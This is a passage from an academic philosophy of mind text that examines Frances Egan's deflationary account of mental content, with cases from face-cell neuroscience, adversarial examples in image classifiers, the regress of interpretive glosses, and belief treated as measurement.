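Here f is the list of numbers that describes the face, s is a list of weights for the cell, and c is a constant. The dot product s · f multiplies each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the results. A made-up example with four dimensions shows how it works:

| | Face width | Eye height | Skin tone | Skin texture | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
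| The face | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Weights of a shape cell | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Weights of an appearance cell | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

If the width increases to 4, the shape cell's result rises to 9 and the appearance cell's stays at 7. Some changes cancel out, so a width of 2 and an eye height of 3 give the shape cell a result of 7 again. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by designing sets of faces for individual cells. Faces that looked very different produced nearly the same response when the formula gave them the same result, which counts against the idea that each cell stands for a particular person.

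Chang and Tsao also used the formula in reverse, to estimate a face's 50 numbers from the cells' responses. They first estimated the weights from the responses to 1,999 faces, and then used the responses to the remaining face to estimate its numbers. When they compared this estimate with 40 candidate faces, the closest candidate was the right one about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

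### Whether face cells meet the conditions

Heemskerk points out that the shape cells and the appearance cells both compute a dot product, but Chang and Tsao treat them as different kinds because one encodes shape and the other appearance. They cannot be sorting the cells by location, since some cells of each kind are found in both locations. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish the cells by content.

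The obvious reply is that cells with different weights compute different functions, just as doubling and tripling are different functions. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights. They record how the cell responds to features of faces, and we have not explained how the monkey recognises anyone unless we say which features these are.

This answer is more convincing if we look only at the inputs each cell uses. In the table, the shape cell and the appearance cell each double one input and add another. Described that way, they compute the same function, like the filters in the eye and the ear, and differ in where their inputs come from. So Egan should probably accept that neuroscientists do not always sort cells by function alone. But she can say that they are sorting these cells by what normally makes them fire, which is a causal matter.

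Egan also requires that a change in an essential property change the system itself. Heemskerk takes this to mean that the change must affect how, or how well, the system performs the capacity. To show that content passes this test, Heemskerk uses encoding and decoding. A cell's firing encodes the width of a face if some function maps widths to firing rates. Decoding recovers the width from the firing so that the system can use it.

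Researchers can often decode more from a cell than the rest of the brain can. Suppose a cell fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but the cells it connects to react to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher recording from the cell could then distinguish colours that the animal could not. Heemskerk therefore restricts content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. Following Neander, Heemskerk argues that this also means a colour cell cannot represent "green until 2040 and blue afterwards" if nothing in the system keeps track of the date.

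With this restriction in place, any change in content should make a difference in later processing. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become as blank as a mannequin's, but that each gives off its own sound. The cells that responded to shape now respond to these sounds, and later areas can decode them. The system has changed, because the monkey has either lost the capacity to recognise faces or must be using a different method, with different weights.

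This thought experiment changes too much besides content. Sounds would have to reach the cells by a new route, so the system itself would be different. Egan's own examples keep everything inside the head the same and vary only what is outside. Chang and Tsao's experiment suggests such a case, because their monkeys looked at pictures on a screen. If a monkey had only ever seen pictures, we might say that its cells represented pictures rather than faces, even though they fired in exactly the same way. Heemskerk could reply that the content is the arrangement of features, which a face and its picture share. But content is bound to pass the test if we always choose as the content whatever stays the same while the system does.

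### Whether covariation is enough

A deflationist can describe the whole case without mentioning content. The cells' firing varies with the arrangement of a face's features, and later areas respond differently to different patterns of firing, so the monkey can respond differently to different faces. Egan makes the same argument about the toad's T5-2 cells. She argues that calling them representations of worm-like motion is a convenient way to describe what they respond to, but that a scientist could say everything more directly in causal terms.

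Heemskerk's definitions allow this redescription. By these definitions, the height of mercury in a thermometer encodes the temperature, and a thermostat can use it. The definitions do not say when an encoding is accurate, and accuracy plays no part in the data either. Chang and Tsao found that their model explained about 57% of the variation in the cells' responses, and they estimated that about 72% could be explained after allowing for noise. The gap is a shortcoming of the model and does not show that the cells sometimes misrepresented a face.

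A realist could try to use decoding to account for error. Suppose an experimenter stimulates some shape cells so that they fire as they would for a wider face, and the monkey mistakes one companion for another. Later areas decode a face that does not match the one in front of the monkey, and this mismatch seems to explain the mistake. The deflationist will reply that later areas reacted as they normally do to a wider face. That explains what the monkey did, but not why the reaction was a mistake rather than just unusual. To explain that, Heemskerk would have to add something like Shea's account of success.

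Heemskerk's contents are also much more limited than those realists usually defend. The study gives a technical definition of shape but not of a face, so Heemskerk concedes that "face" is only a gloss. On this view, the remaining contents need only be as definite as other things scientists test, including mathematical functions. That is a reasonable standard, since one gate can count as computing either AND or OR. But if the theory's only contents are the features that cells respond to and later areas use, Egan's account already includes them under another name.

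It is also uncertain how the monkey's brain uses these cells. Chang and Tsao recorded them one after another, but a brain would have to decode cells that fire at the same time. In *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that the study cracked the code for recognising individual faces.

More recent work suggests that a cell's weights are not fixed. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and followed the responses in 20-millisecond steps. At first, face cells responded to faces and objects in the same pattern, which is useful for detecting that something is a face. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the pattern for faces changed within 20 milliseconds. In one face area, 62% of the cells reversed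 their response to the main dimensions, so that a feature that had made a cell fire faster now made it fire more slowly. Cells also became sensitive to finer details that distinguish individuals. If face cells have contents, what a given firing rate represents can change within a single glance. Deflationists must also allow for this change when they describe what the cells respond to.

### Images that fool a neural network

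Content might be hardest to do without when explaining error. Facchin argues that mathematical content and the environment alone cannot satisfactorily explain some errors made by artificial neural networks.

These networks classify images by taking in a list of numbers for the pixels and giving a probability for each label, such as "cat" or "dog". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the network gives a high probability to a wrong label. In some cases, changing one pixel is enough to cause the error.

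Egan explains some failures as miscalculations, as when a hand overshoots a cup because the brain computed too long a movement. Facchin notes that this explanation works because the size of the overshoot grows with the size of the miscalculation. Mathematical contents can explain errors only if the two are systematically related, and for adversarial examples they don't seem to be. Engineers already knew what kind of function these networks compute, yet the errors surprised them. An image that fools one network will also often fool others in the same way, even though the networks have different parameters (internal settings) and therefore different mathematical contents.

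Facchin adds that researchers' own explanations mention cognitive content. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine would give to altered images, and people did much better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks fail to distinguish looking like a thing from appearing to be that thing. A plush toy, for example, can look like a tiger without anyone taking it for one. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on features that predict the right label in ordinary images but that slight alterations can disrupt. Facchin thinks this explanation involves content too, because the features are meant to capture the everyday idea of representing a thing's noticeable properties, and because people judge which images are alike.

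The best deflationist answer is that different parameters can produce nearly the same function, just as two algorithms can compute Marr's filter. Suppose a simple network takes the brightness of 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 1 or −1, and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A photograph of a cat scores 20. If every pixel is then made 0.03 darker where the weight is 1 and 0.03 lighter where it is −1, each change is hard to see, but together they lower the score by 30, to −10, and the network outputs "dog".

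Suppose a second network has the opposite weights for 100 of the pixels but also gives the original photograph a score of 20. The same alteration raises its score by 3 through those pixels and lowers it by 27 through the rest, so the score falls to −4 and this network also answers "dog". Real networks are far more complicated, but the example explains, using only arithmetic, how a tiny change can have a large effect and how networks with different parameters can share an error.

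The deflationist still has to explain why separate networks end up with similar weights, and can appeal to the ecological component to do so. Facchin doubts that this will work, because a network's only contact with the world is its training data, and adversarial examples still transfer between networks with different training data. But two collections of photographs can share no photographs and still contain the same statistical patterns. If cats tend to come with a certain fine texture in both collections, networks trained on either may learn to rely on it. The texture can predict the label "cat", as smoke predicts fire, without the network representing it.

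The deflationist can also point out that the fooled network has not miscalculated, just as Marr's filter has not when a shadow sets it off. The network's answer is an error only because people wanted the label "cat". A brain has no designers to set such a standard, so the example gives little support to the idea that brain states have accuracy conditions of their own.

Facchin's more general point is harder to dismiss. Miscalculating the square root of 75 doesn't explain why I fail to grasp a cup, unless the number is something like an estimate of the cup's distance. And if it is, my brain seems to represent distance and not just a number. Egan would have to say that the state normally varies with the cup's distance and controls how far the arm extends. When the state has a value that normally goes with a nearer cup, the arm stops short. This explains the failure, but it connects the number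 with distance only through causes and what is normal.

### Taking something to be a sphere

In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen argues that we need content to explain how people respond to what they see. A picture of a shaded ball might show a real sphere or a lighting effect. The visual system performs the same computation in either case, and Matthen calls the result "C". People who reach for something that produces C cup their hands, and if they see it on a slope, they expect it to roll.

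According to Matthen, they have learned that spheres roll, not that things which produce C roll. They know the difference because they can check by touch whether something is a sphere. So they expect this object to roll because they take it to be a sphere. Matthen adds that the tendency to take it as a sphere might be innate. If children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rainforest all came to treat such objects as spheres without much experience of spheres, the content "sphere" would belong to the visual system rather than to a theorist's commentary on it.

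Egan replies that Matthen has not shown that content individuates computational states. To show this, one would have to examine actual models and ask what they imply about the same mechanism in other circumstances. Egan does not dispute that our experience presents things as being a certain way, but she denies that the unconscious states behind it must therefore have content too.

The individuation condition is too strict, so Matthen does not need to meet it. The more serious difficulty is that the example mixes the person with the visual system. A causal account seems enough to explain the cupped hands, because things that produce C are usually round and cupped hands fit round things. The expectation is different because it draws on the person's belief that spheres roll, and what that belief is about seems to matter. A deflationist can say that the visual state normally occurs when there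 is a sphere, and that it leads to the same further states as feeling a sphere does. That may explain, without giving the visual state content, how vision uses the belief, but it takes the belief's own content for granted.

Matthen also suggests that the two kinds of content answer different questions. Biologists who study bird migration ask both how birds navigate and why migrating benefits them. Similarly, we might recognise spheres by computing C, and have a mechanism that computes C because detecting spheres is useful. Egan agrees that a computational theory does not fully explain why an animal has a certain mechanism, but she doubts that the rest of the explanation requires content. Biologists do not need content to explain why some creatures have compound eyes, for example. We could say that the mechanism that computes C spread because it helped our ancestors handle round objects. This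 explanation refers to the objects and what our ancestors did with them, but not to accuracy conditions.

### What counts as success

Shea does use such histories to derive accuracy conditions. Egan objects that his choice of content is pragmatic, and she also argues that the contents explain nothing. She accepts that the facts Shea describes are real and explain behaviour. But they are facts about internal states, correlations and how behaviours became established, and one can state them all without mentioning representation.

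Shea thinks content captures patterns we would otherwise miss. A rat might recognise a place by its smell, by a landmark or by the light from a window, and it might get from there to food by running, climbing or swimming. If we listed every input and movement separately, we would overlook the fact that the inputs all come from one place and the movements all lead to food. Egan agrees that this pattern matters, but she thinks we can describe it by saying that one inner state correlates with the place and another tends to bring about the arrival at food. On her view, these states connect the inputs with the movements, and calling them representations adds nothing.

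Shea answers that correlations explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not which outcomes are successes. A rat that runs to its food also reliably leaves footprints, and the same correlations help explain both outcomes. Only finding food counts as a success, because it reinforced the rat's behaviour.

Shea uses another case to show how much the facts about success can settle. One state correlates with the colour of surfaces and another with motion in small parts of the scene. The brain combines many such states into one that correlates with a whole object's direction of motion. The animal learned to reach in a certain way because the object was moving in that direction, so colour does not help explain why the reaching was rewarded, but it does help explain why the combined state correlates with the object's direction. On Shea's account, the contents of the earlier states must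 therefore fit together in the way the computation combines them. Shea argues that this requirement is demanding and depends on causes, not on anyone's interests.

Egan could add the history of reinforcement to her theory and then explain which outcomes are successes without mentioning content. Shea wrote in an earlier book that an opponent who accepts all these facts disagrees only about the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal.

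Whether content is idle depends on how far the facts narrow the choice of content. If they pick out a single condition for each state, Shea can identify content with them, and content would then explain behaviour because those facts do. Explaining temperature by the motion of molecules does not make temperature idle. But if the facts fit several conditions, as Egan thinks they do for the frog, they can explain the animal's success, and choosing among those conditions adds nothing to the explanation. So the objection to Shea that content is idle depends on the objection that theorists' interests have to settle what the content is.

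### How neuroscientists find a vehicle

Even if a finished theory could do without content, scientists might need content to reach it. Mace and Roskies argue that researchers rely on content to find the vehicles that Egan regards as real. Researchers begin with an experimental variable, such as the onset of a cue or some feature of a stimulus, and look for neural activity that varies with it. They provisionally treat the activity as representing the variable and propose a computation. The results may lead them to revise what they take the vehicle to be, for instance from the rate of spikes to their timing, or from one cell to a population of cells. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe the result in purely causal terms, but they think leaving content out of the theory ignores how scientists arrived at it.

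Egan replies that experimental variables help determine content but are not themselves contents. She also argues that a content ascription used as a placeholder during the search for a theory need not appear in the finished version. Theorists want their theories to hold even in environments where the ascription that guided them would make no sense.

The research on faces supports her second point. Chang and Tsao found their cells by showing monkeys faces and other objects and selecting the cells that preferred faces. They needed the idea that these cells have something to do with faces in order to find them. But their formula relates firing to 50 measured features, and even Heemskerk regards "face" as a gloss on it. So ascribing content can be essential to a discovery even if the ascription isn't part of the resulting theory.

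The distinction between variables and contents is also sound. Suppose a face cell fires strongly when the monkey sees a round clock. The experimental variable on that trial is the clock, and the strong response is another result. Only someone who has already assigned the cell the content "face" can call that response a mistake. Experimenters can record the cell's response to every object they have without deciding whether any of those responses were mistakes.

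### Which activity is the vehicle

Mace and Roskies's argument leaves Egan with the different problem of telling one vehicle from another. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that to establish that a vehicle is real, scientists must be able to find the same pattern of activity again at other times, in other brains and with other instruments. But it is often unclear what makes two patterns the same. Researchers can identify a group of neurons that was active during some behaviour by making them glow green, but the vehicle might be the arrangement of those neurons, the connections between them or the places they send signals to. No two brains match exactly in any of these respects, and a single brain changes over time. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace describes a similar uncertainty about what stores a memory, where the candidates include molecules, synapses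 and groups of neurons.

Neuroscientists deal with this by coarse-graining, or ignoring some differences between patterns. For example, they average the activity of many cells or smooth out the exact timing of spikes. Mace compares this to recognising the word "cat" in different typefaces. Readers know which differences between letters to ignore, but neuroscientists often don't know which differences in activity matter to the brain, so they might group patterns that the brain treats differently or discard a detail that it uses.

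More experiments do not automatically solve this. To check that an instrument detects real vehicles, researchers would already need to know what some of the vehicles are. They can also stimulate the brain, but this usually affects many things at once, so they may not be able to tell which one produced the result. Mace concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice, but that it does not show that the patterns it yields are real vehicles.

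Face cells show how coarse-graining can mislead. For their decoding, Chang and Tsao averaged each cell's activity from 50 to 300 milliseconds after a face appeared. If Shi and colleagues are right, the cells change their response pattern during this period. Researchers looked at shorter periods and saw that the relation between faces and firing had reversed. They did not have to settle what the cells represent, or whether they represent anything, to see that the longer average had hidden a difference.

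The next step would be to find out which differences in a signal affect the cells that receive it. Heemskerk's restriction on decoding helps Egan here. If later cells respond the same way to 50 and 100 spikes per second, Egan's realization function can assign both rates to the same vehicle. Experimenters can test this by altering a cell's activity and recording how later cells respond, without saying what the activity is about.

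They may not find a single answer, because one area might respond to a cell's average firing rate while another responds to the exact timing of its spikes. The same burst of activity would then belong to one vehicle for the first area and a different vehicle for the second. Egan could accept both groupings as real, as she can with the three-voltage gate.

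## Beliefs, and the people who supply the gloss

On Egan's view, the firing of a V1 cell has an accuracy condition only relative to a gloss, and someone has to supply the gloss. A neuroscientist who writes that the cell represents edges seems to have beliefs about cells and edges, and some aim in writing the sentence. If these beliefs and aims had content independently of any gloss, deflationism would be true of the cells but false of the people who study them. But Egan applies her three claims to mental states in general, including a neuroscientist's beliefs.

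### The regress

Mace and Roskies wonder whether cognitive science should also explain how people come to give glosses, and whether a pragmatic account could do this "without remainder". Their worry can be turned into an argument:

1. A mental state has content only relative to a gloss.
2. Only somebody who already has mental states with content can give a gloss.
3. By the first premise, those states have content only relative to a further gloss.
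4. By the second premise, the further gloss needs somebody with contentful states too, and so on.
5. So the series never ends, or it goes round in a circle, or some mental content does not depend on a gloss.

The last option contradicts the first premise. The other two look no better, because every state would have to get its content from another state that had none of its own.

A psychologist can describe a neuroscientist's beliefs, a colleague can describe the psychologist's, and so on without end. This is harmless if people have their beliefs anyway, but it is a problem for the view that the content of a belief depends on the description.

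Critics of Daniel Dennett raised the same difficulty. Dennett holds that we attribute beliefs to people to make sense of their behaviour, without claiming that they have states with those contents in their heads. Toon quotes two of these critics, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who grant that the content of Mike's attitude may depend on Ike's attitude, but ask "whence comes the content of Ike's attitude?"

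A deflationist could avoid the regress by limiting the view to subpersonal states and allowing that people's beliefs have content of their own. Something would then have to give beliefs their content, and if natural relations can do this for a neuroscientist's beliefs, it is harder to insist that they cannot do it for states of a frog's brain.

### Cognitive collapse

Mental fictionalists already faced a version of this problem. A fictionalist about neural states need not treat scientists' own thoughts as fictions, but mental fictionalism also covers ordinary beliefs and desires. In Toon's version, someone who says "Tom believes the train to Exeter departs at 12.03" is pretending that Tom has an inner notebook with the time written in it. The speaker uses this pretence to say something true about Tom's behaviour, such as that he will hurry to the platform at 12.02. There is no notebook, but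 the pattern of behaviour is real whether or not anyone describes it.

The "cognitive collapse" objection to fictionalism is that pretending seems to be a mental state with content. Pretending that Tom has a notebook, for example, seems to mean imagining that he has one. The fictionalist would then be relying on the same kind of state that fictionalism treats as fictional.

Toon thinks this objection is worse than the similar charge against eliminativists, that nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. Paul Churchland replied that the charge assumes a common-sense account of assertion, which eliminativists reject. Fictionalists cannot give the same reply, because pretending is part of their theory. Nor can they treat imagining as just another pattern in behaviour. On Toon's analysis, we describe such patterns by means of a fiction, so explaining the fiction by what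 people imagine would be circular.

Toon's solution is to treat pretence as a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. An actor at the end of a long tour of J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* may be thinking about his weekend plans while he plays the inspector. He is still pretending to be the inspector, even though he is no longer imagining that he is.

The example shows that people can pretend without imagining anything at that moment, but not that they can pretend without any contentful state. Suppose the actor went mad during the second act and came to believe he really was an inspector. He might say the same lines in the same way, but he would no longer be pretending, and the obvious explanation is that he has forgotten it is a play. Toon could answer that the difference lies in the actor's wider behaviour, since a sane actor goes home after the show and a deluded one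 might go to the police station.

Other philosophers look for an explanation inside the head. *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* calls for a theory of the mental mechanisms that enable people to pretend. Toon could accept such mechanisms, as long as describing them does not require content.

Toon's solution also assumes that the lines of a play mean something, and Toon accepts that spoken and written words really do have content. But the fictionalist cannot explain this content as Paul Grice's work suggests, which is roughly that a speaker means that it is raining if the speaker intends a hearer to believe that it is raining. For Toon, having certain beliefs and intentions partly consists in saying certain things. A dog, for example, can know where it lives, but it could hardly believe that inequality threatens democracy. It would be circular to explain the content of words by beliefs that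 are themselves explained by words.

Toon sketches an alternative based on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland. It starts with imagined creatures without language who tend to copy one another, reward those who conform and punish those who do not. They develop customs, some of which involve tools with a proper use, such as a screwdriver for turning screws. Sounds could acquire proper uses in the same way, for example as names. On this account, a sound's meaning is roughly its use according to the community's norms. Toon does not claim to have a full theory of meaning, and concludes that fictionalism is incomplete but coherent.

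Toon still has to explain why words can have content if inner states cannot. Toon answers that our ordinary concept of representation applies to things that represent by social convention, and no conventions govern what is inside people's heads. This is a reason to reject the inner notebook, taken literally, but not the states that Shea or Neander describe, because their theories do not use the ordinary concept. Toon allows that someone might develop a coherent technical concept, but thinks nobody has done so yet.

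### Belief as measurement

Egan compares ascribing a belief to taking a measurement, as she does with mathematical content. She does not treat beliefs as fictions. When we say "Ana believes that it is raining", we pick out her belief with the "that-clause" "that it is raining". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sets out the usual view, on which the clause gives the content of the belief, and the belief is true if and only if it is raining.

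Jerry Fodor took the clause as a guide to what is in Ana's head. Egan's earlier paper, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the example of believing that Clinton is a Democrat. On Fodor's theory, this is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. If Fodor were right, cognitive science would vindicate everyday talk about beliefs, because its explanations would have the same structure as everyday ones.

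Egan thinks the that-clause works more like the number in a temperature reading. Consider the temperature at noon on three days:

| Day | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 68 |
| Wednesday | 30 | 86 |

Tuesday's reading is twice Monday's in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so we can't conclude that Tuesday was twice as hot. But the rise from Monday to Tuesday equals the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday on both scales, and we can learn something about the weather from that. We have to study temperature to find out which relations between the numbers also hold between the temperatures. Egan similarly notes in *The Structure of Perceptual Experience* that "twice" is not defined for temperature as it is for length.

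That-clauses also have properties that we should not project onto beliefs. The sentence "it is raining" has three words and is in English, but it doesn't follow that Ana's belief has three parts or is in English. According to Egan, when we say that Ana has the belief, we are saying that she has a certain "causal complex", an arrangement of inner causes that helps explain her behaviour. We are not saying that she stands in a substantive relation to something inside her that means that it is raining.

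The clause is still useful for prediction. "It is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" together imply that the match is off, so if Ana believes both, we can expect her not to set out for the match. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that the logical and semantic relations between the sentences we use to ascribe beliefs serve as a model of the causes of behaviour. As with temperature, the model has limits. "It is raining" logically implies infinitely many other sentences, but nobody infers them all.

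### A practice that people enforce

As Orlandi explains, Egan calls common-sense psychology "shallow" because it leaves open how the brain realises beliefs. The causal complex behind Ana's behaviour might include an inner sentence, or it might be spread across a network with no part that corresponds to "rain". If neuroscientists found no inner sentences, they would refute Fodor, but not Ana's friends, whose explanation of her behaviour doesn't depend on inner sentences. This shallowness also protects beliefs from eliminativists who argue that nothing in the brain has the structure beliefs are supposed to have.

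Egan also regards common-sense psychology as regulative, because people enforce it as well as using it to predict one another. Suppose Ana says that the shop is shut and then sets off to buy milk there. A friend will probably ask what she is doing and expect her to explain herself or turn back. Under such pressure, people learn to act consistently with what they say they believe. Egan points out that this makes them more predictable as well as more rational.

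Temperature has no counterpart to this, since it does not change because someone says it should. The difference helps Egan, who can explain why sentences model people's behaviour so well by saying that people have partly shaped their behaviour to fit the sentences. This cannot be the whole explanation, because we also predict what dogs and babies will do by saying what they want, and we cannot hold them to commitments.

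### What corresponds to a choice of scale

Orlandi finds the measurement analogy illuminating but asks what would count as choosing a different scale for beliefs. We can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit without it mattering much, but it matters a great deal whether we say that Ana believes it is raining or believes it is sunny.

Egan's book suggests one answer. In another version of Putnam's thought experiment about duplicates, the lakes on the other planet contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Oscar, on Earth, has beliefs about water, and his twin has beliefs about "twater". Egan holds that these contents can pick out the same causal complex in both, just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature. A scale for beliefs would then be a way of describing them in terms of a particular environment.

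*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that 212 and 100 denote the same property, whereas "water" and "twater" refer to different chemicals. The comparison is not quite fair, because Egan is concerned with what the two descriptions pick out in the twins, and 212 and 100 are different numbers, just as water and twater are different liquids.

A related problem arises when Oscar has a glass of water in front of him. His belief is true if we say he believes the glass contains water, but false if we say he believes it contains twater. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes a correct reading wrong in this way. Egan could say that Oscar's surroundings make "water" the only acceptable description, but a realist would take this as evidence that his surroundings help to fix the content of his belief. Otherwise, Egan must say that whether Oscar is right depends partly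 on who is describing him.

Another possible answer is Stich's view that the beliefs we ascribe to people depend on how similar their outlook is to our own. Each of us, in effect, uses our own beliefs as the scale. Suppose a three-year-old says "Mummy is a judge" without knowing what judges do. A proud grandparent may say the child believes her mother is a judge, while a psychologist who studies children's concepts may deny it. This fits Egan's view that our purposes affect which contents we ascribe. But there is no formula for converting the grandparent's description into the psychologist's, as there is for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

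### Why "rain" goes with umbrellas

Orlandi also points out that the clause "that it is raining" does not distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping that it is. Egan can probably answer this within the analogy. The number 20 does not distinguish 20 °C from 20 kilograms either, so we add a unit to show which magnitude we are measuring. The verbs "believes" and "hopes" could likewise show what kind of causal role the state plays.

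Orlandi's more serious question is why "it is raining" picks out the state that makes Ana take an umbrella and not, say, one that makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can answer that an inner representation of the fact that it is raining guides what Ana does.

Egan can answer that we choose that-clauses by looking at the publicly observable causes and effects of people's states. Rain normally causes a certain state, and if Ana wants to stay dry, that state normally leads her to take an umbrella. We call it the belief that it is raining because of these links, so it is unsurprising that people we describe as having this belief tend to take umbrellas. In the same way, it is unsurprising that a thermometer reads 100 °C in boiling water, since people set up the Celsius scale to make it so.

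This works less well when the object of a belief has no simple effect on the believer. People have beliefs about Napoleon and about the number two, but nobody alive has met Napoleon, and a number cannot cause anything. Ana's state is linked to Napoleon by a long chain of books, lessons and conversations in which people used his name. To explain why the clause fits her state, Egan would have to appeal to what other people's words mean.

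### Reasons and causes

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, raised a different objection in 2026, drawing on Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars distinguished the "manifest image" of the world, in which people think and act for reasons, from the "scientific image". He also contrasted the space of reasons, where we ask whether a belief is justified, with the space of causes, where we ask what produced it.

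Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, agrees that attempts to naturalise content are probably doomed, but denies that this makes content second-rate. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientific explanations, as Egan understands them, may mention only causal relations.
2. This restriction is a condition of doing science and not something that scientists discovered.
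3. So content would be missing from scientific explanations whether or not it was real.
4. So its absence does not show that it is any less real than the things science describes.

A scientific account that leaves out content cannot thereby show that content does not exist. Chirimuuta objects to a passage in which Egan says that eliminativists such as Stich and Chomsky are right in a sense, because content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic account of our cognitive capacities. Chirimuuta takes this to mean that if Egan had to choose between the scientific and manifest images, she would give up the manifest one. If content does not belong in the space of causes, the space of reasons likewise has "the right to be left alone".

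Egan replies that we do not have to choose, and that deflationism does justice to both images. She rejects a philosophical mixture of the two. She denies both that a theory of our cognitive capacities must describe them in terms of content and that common-sense psychology is an early version of Fodor's theory. She also doubts that reasons and causes can be separated as neatly as Chirimuuta suggests. When we say that Ana stayed at home because she believed it was raining, we give a cause of her behaviour and also show that it made sense.

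The reply makes clear that Egan does not want to abolish talk of reasons. But it does not show that content is less real because scientific theories omit it, and Chirimuuta seems to be right about this. Egan's main argument, however, is that natural facts leave content indeterminate. Chirimuuta does not answer this argument in the frog's case, because frogs do not exchange reasons and nothing else fixes the content of R. But Chirimuuta can say that we should never have expected causal facts alone to fix what Ana believes.

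This would also stop the regress, because a neuroscientist's beliefs would have content in the space of reasons without needing a gloss. To accept it, Egan would have to give up the claim that all mental content depends on somebody's purposes. Those who do accept it have to explain how beings with reasons developed from animals that had none.

### Perceptual experience

One might also try to stop the regress at conscious experience. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, holds that people make up their beliefs by ascribing them to themselves, and that doing so brings the beliefs into existence. These ascriptions don't depend on further ascriptions because, on this view, consciousness is the basis of all content.

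Egan has more to explain, because she also denies that experiences stand in a substantive representation relation to objects. On her view, a visual experience of a red tomato is the type of experience that normally occurs when someone faces a red tomato in good light with open eyes. We use objects to sort experiences, much as we use numbers to sort temperatures. We can also treat "there is a red tomato" as an accuracy condition, which is useful if we want to know whether the experience justifies a belief. But Egan thinks we could describe the experience without doing so, and that the experience represents the tomato only "in a very thin sense".

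Egan says much the same about pain. Philosophers disagree about whether the pain of a sprained ankle means that there is tissue damage or that one should keep weight off the foot. She thinks the first description draws attention to the cause of the pain and the second to the effects of walking on the ankle, so there is no need to choose between them.

Orlandi notes that this account does not say what the experience of facing a tomato consists in, so the experience might still be a state that represents the tomato. Egan has shown how we could sort experiences without assuming that they have content, but not that they have no content of their own.

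### Whether the regress stops

The measurement analogy gives Egan a good reply to the second premise of the regress argument. A nurse can take a patient's temperature even if nobody has ever taken the nurse's, because the nurse has a temperature anyway. Similarly, the causal complexes that lead a neuroscientist to write "these cells represent edges" exist even if nobody has described them as beliefs. Cognitive science could in principle describe these causes and so explain how the neuroscientist came to write the sentence. In the comments on her précis, Egan accepts that scientists begin by describing the capacities they study in terms of content, but denies that their explanations must do so too. She can say the same about the capacity to give a gloss.

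However, explaining how someone came to write a sentence does not explain what the sentence means. Physicists can use numbers to describe temperatures without first explaining what numbers are about, but the sentences Egan uses to describe beliefs can serve as a scale only because they have meanings. If "it is raining" meant nothing, or meant that the shop was shut, Ana's friends could not use it to predict that she would take an umbrella. The analogy therefore removes the need for an endless series of minds, but it takes the meaning of public language for granted.

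Egan cannot get this meaning from speakers' beliefs and intentions without circularity. *Three Views of Language* calls the view that meaning comes from speakers' mental states "the priority of the mental" and argues against it. Egan could also reject that view and instead adopt something like Toon's sketch, in which a community's customs give words their proper uses. This would be some progress, because we can watch people correct a child who says "rain" when it is snowing, whereas V1 cells do not belong to a community that corrects them.

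But the argument from indeterminacy applies to language too. Quine's "gavagai" example was originally about speech, and a community that rewards people for saying the word when there is a rabbit also rewards them for saying it when there is a rabbit stage. Egan appeals to public language to explain why theorists write "fly" and not "fly stage". She therefore assumes that words have a more definite meaning than the frog's R does, but the way people use words seems to leave similar rival interpretations open.

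Her best option may be to say that people can use their own words without interpreting them. If English speakers ask whether "rain" means rain, the answer is trivially yes, and they can go on to describe Ana, the frog and the cells in V1. Their sentences would still be useful to them even if a foreign linguist might be able to translate those sentences in more than one way. The regress would then end in the ordinary use of language, which needs no prior gloss.

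This is a deflationary view of words as well as minds. A realist will say that it leaves out what makes "rain" mean rain in the first place. But anyone who thinks a natural relation fixes the meaning of English words, regardless of people's interests, would have to find that relation, and Egan thinks nobody has found one for the frog's brain states.

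## Whether the middle position is stable

Egan is a realist about vehicles and computations but not about content. Critics on both sides think that anyone who holds both views will have to give up one of them and become either a realist about content or an eliminativist.

### Ramsey's dilemma

Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, uses "deflationism" more broadly than Egan does. The term covers views on which representational theories can be useful, or even accurate, although nothing in the brain objectively does the job of a representation, as well as views on which content depends on our goals or interpretations. Ramsey examines three versions and argues that each either misdescribes what scientists do or turns into plain realism or eliminativism. This dilemma threatens fictionalism, instrumentalism and Egan's intentional gloss, all of which the chapter discusses.

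If fictionalists mean that neuroscientists already treat content as a fiction, they seem to misdescribe people who spend years trying to find out what a cell represents. If they only recommend treating it as one, they agree with eliminativists about what the brain contains. Instrumentalists judge a theory by its predictions and do not ask whether the things it mentions exist. But we can ask them why the predictions come true. They are realists if they answer that something in the brain stands in for the cup or the corner of the box, and eliminativists who keep the vocabulary if they answer that nothing does.

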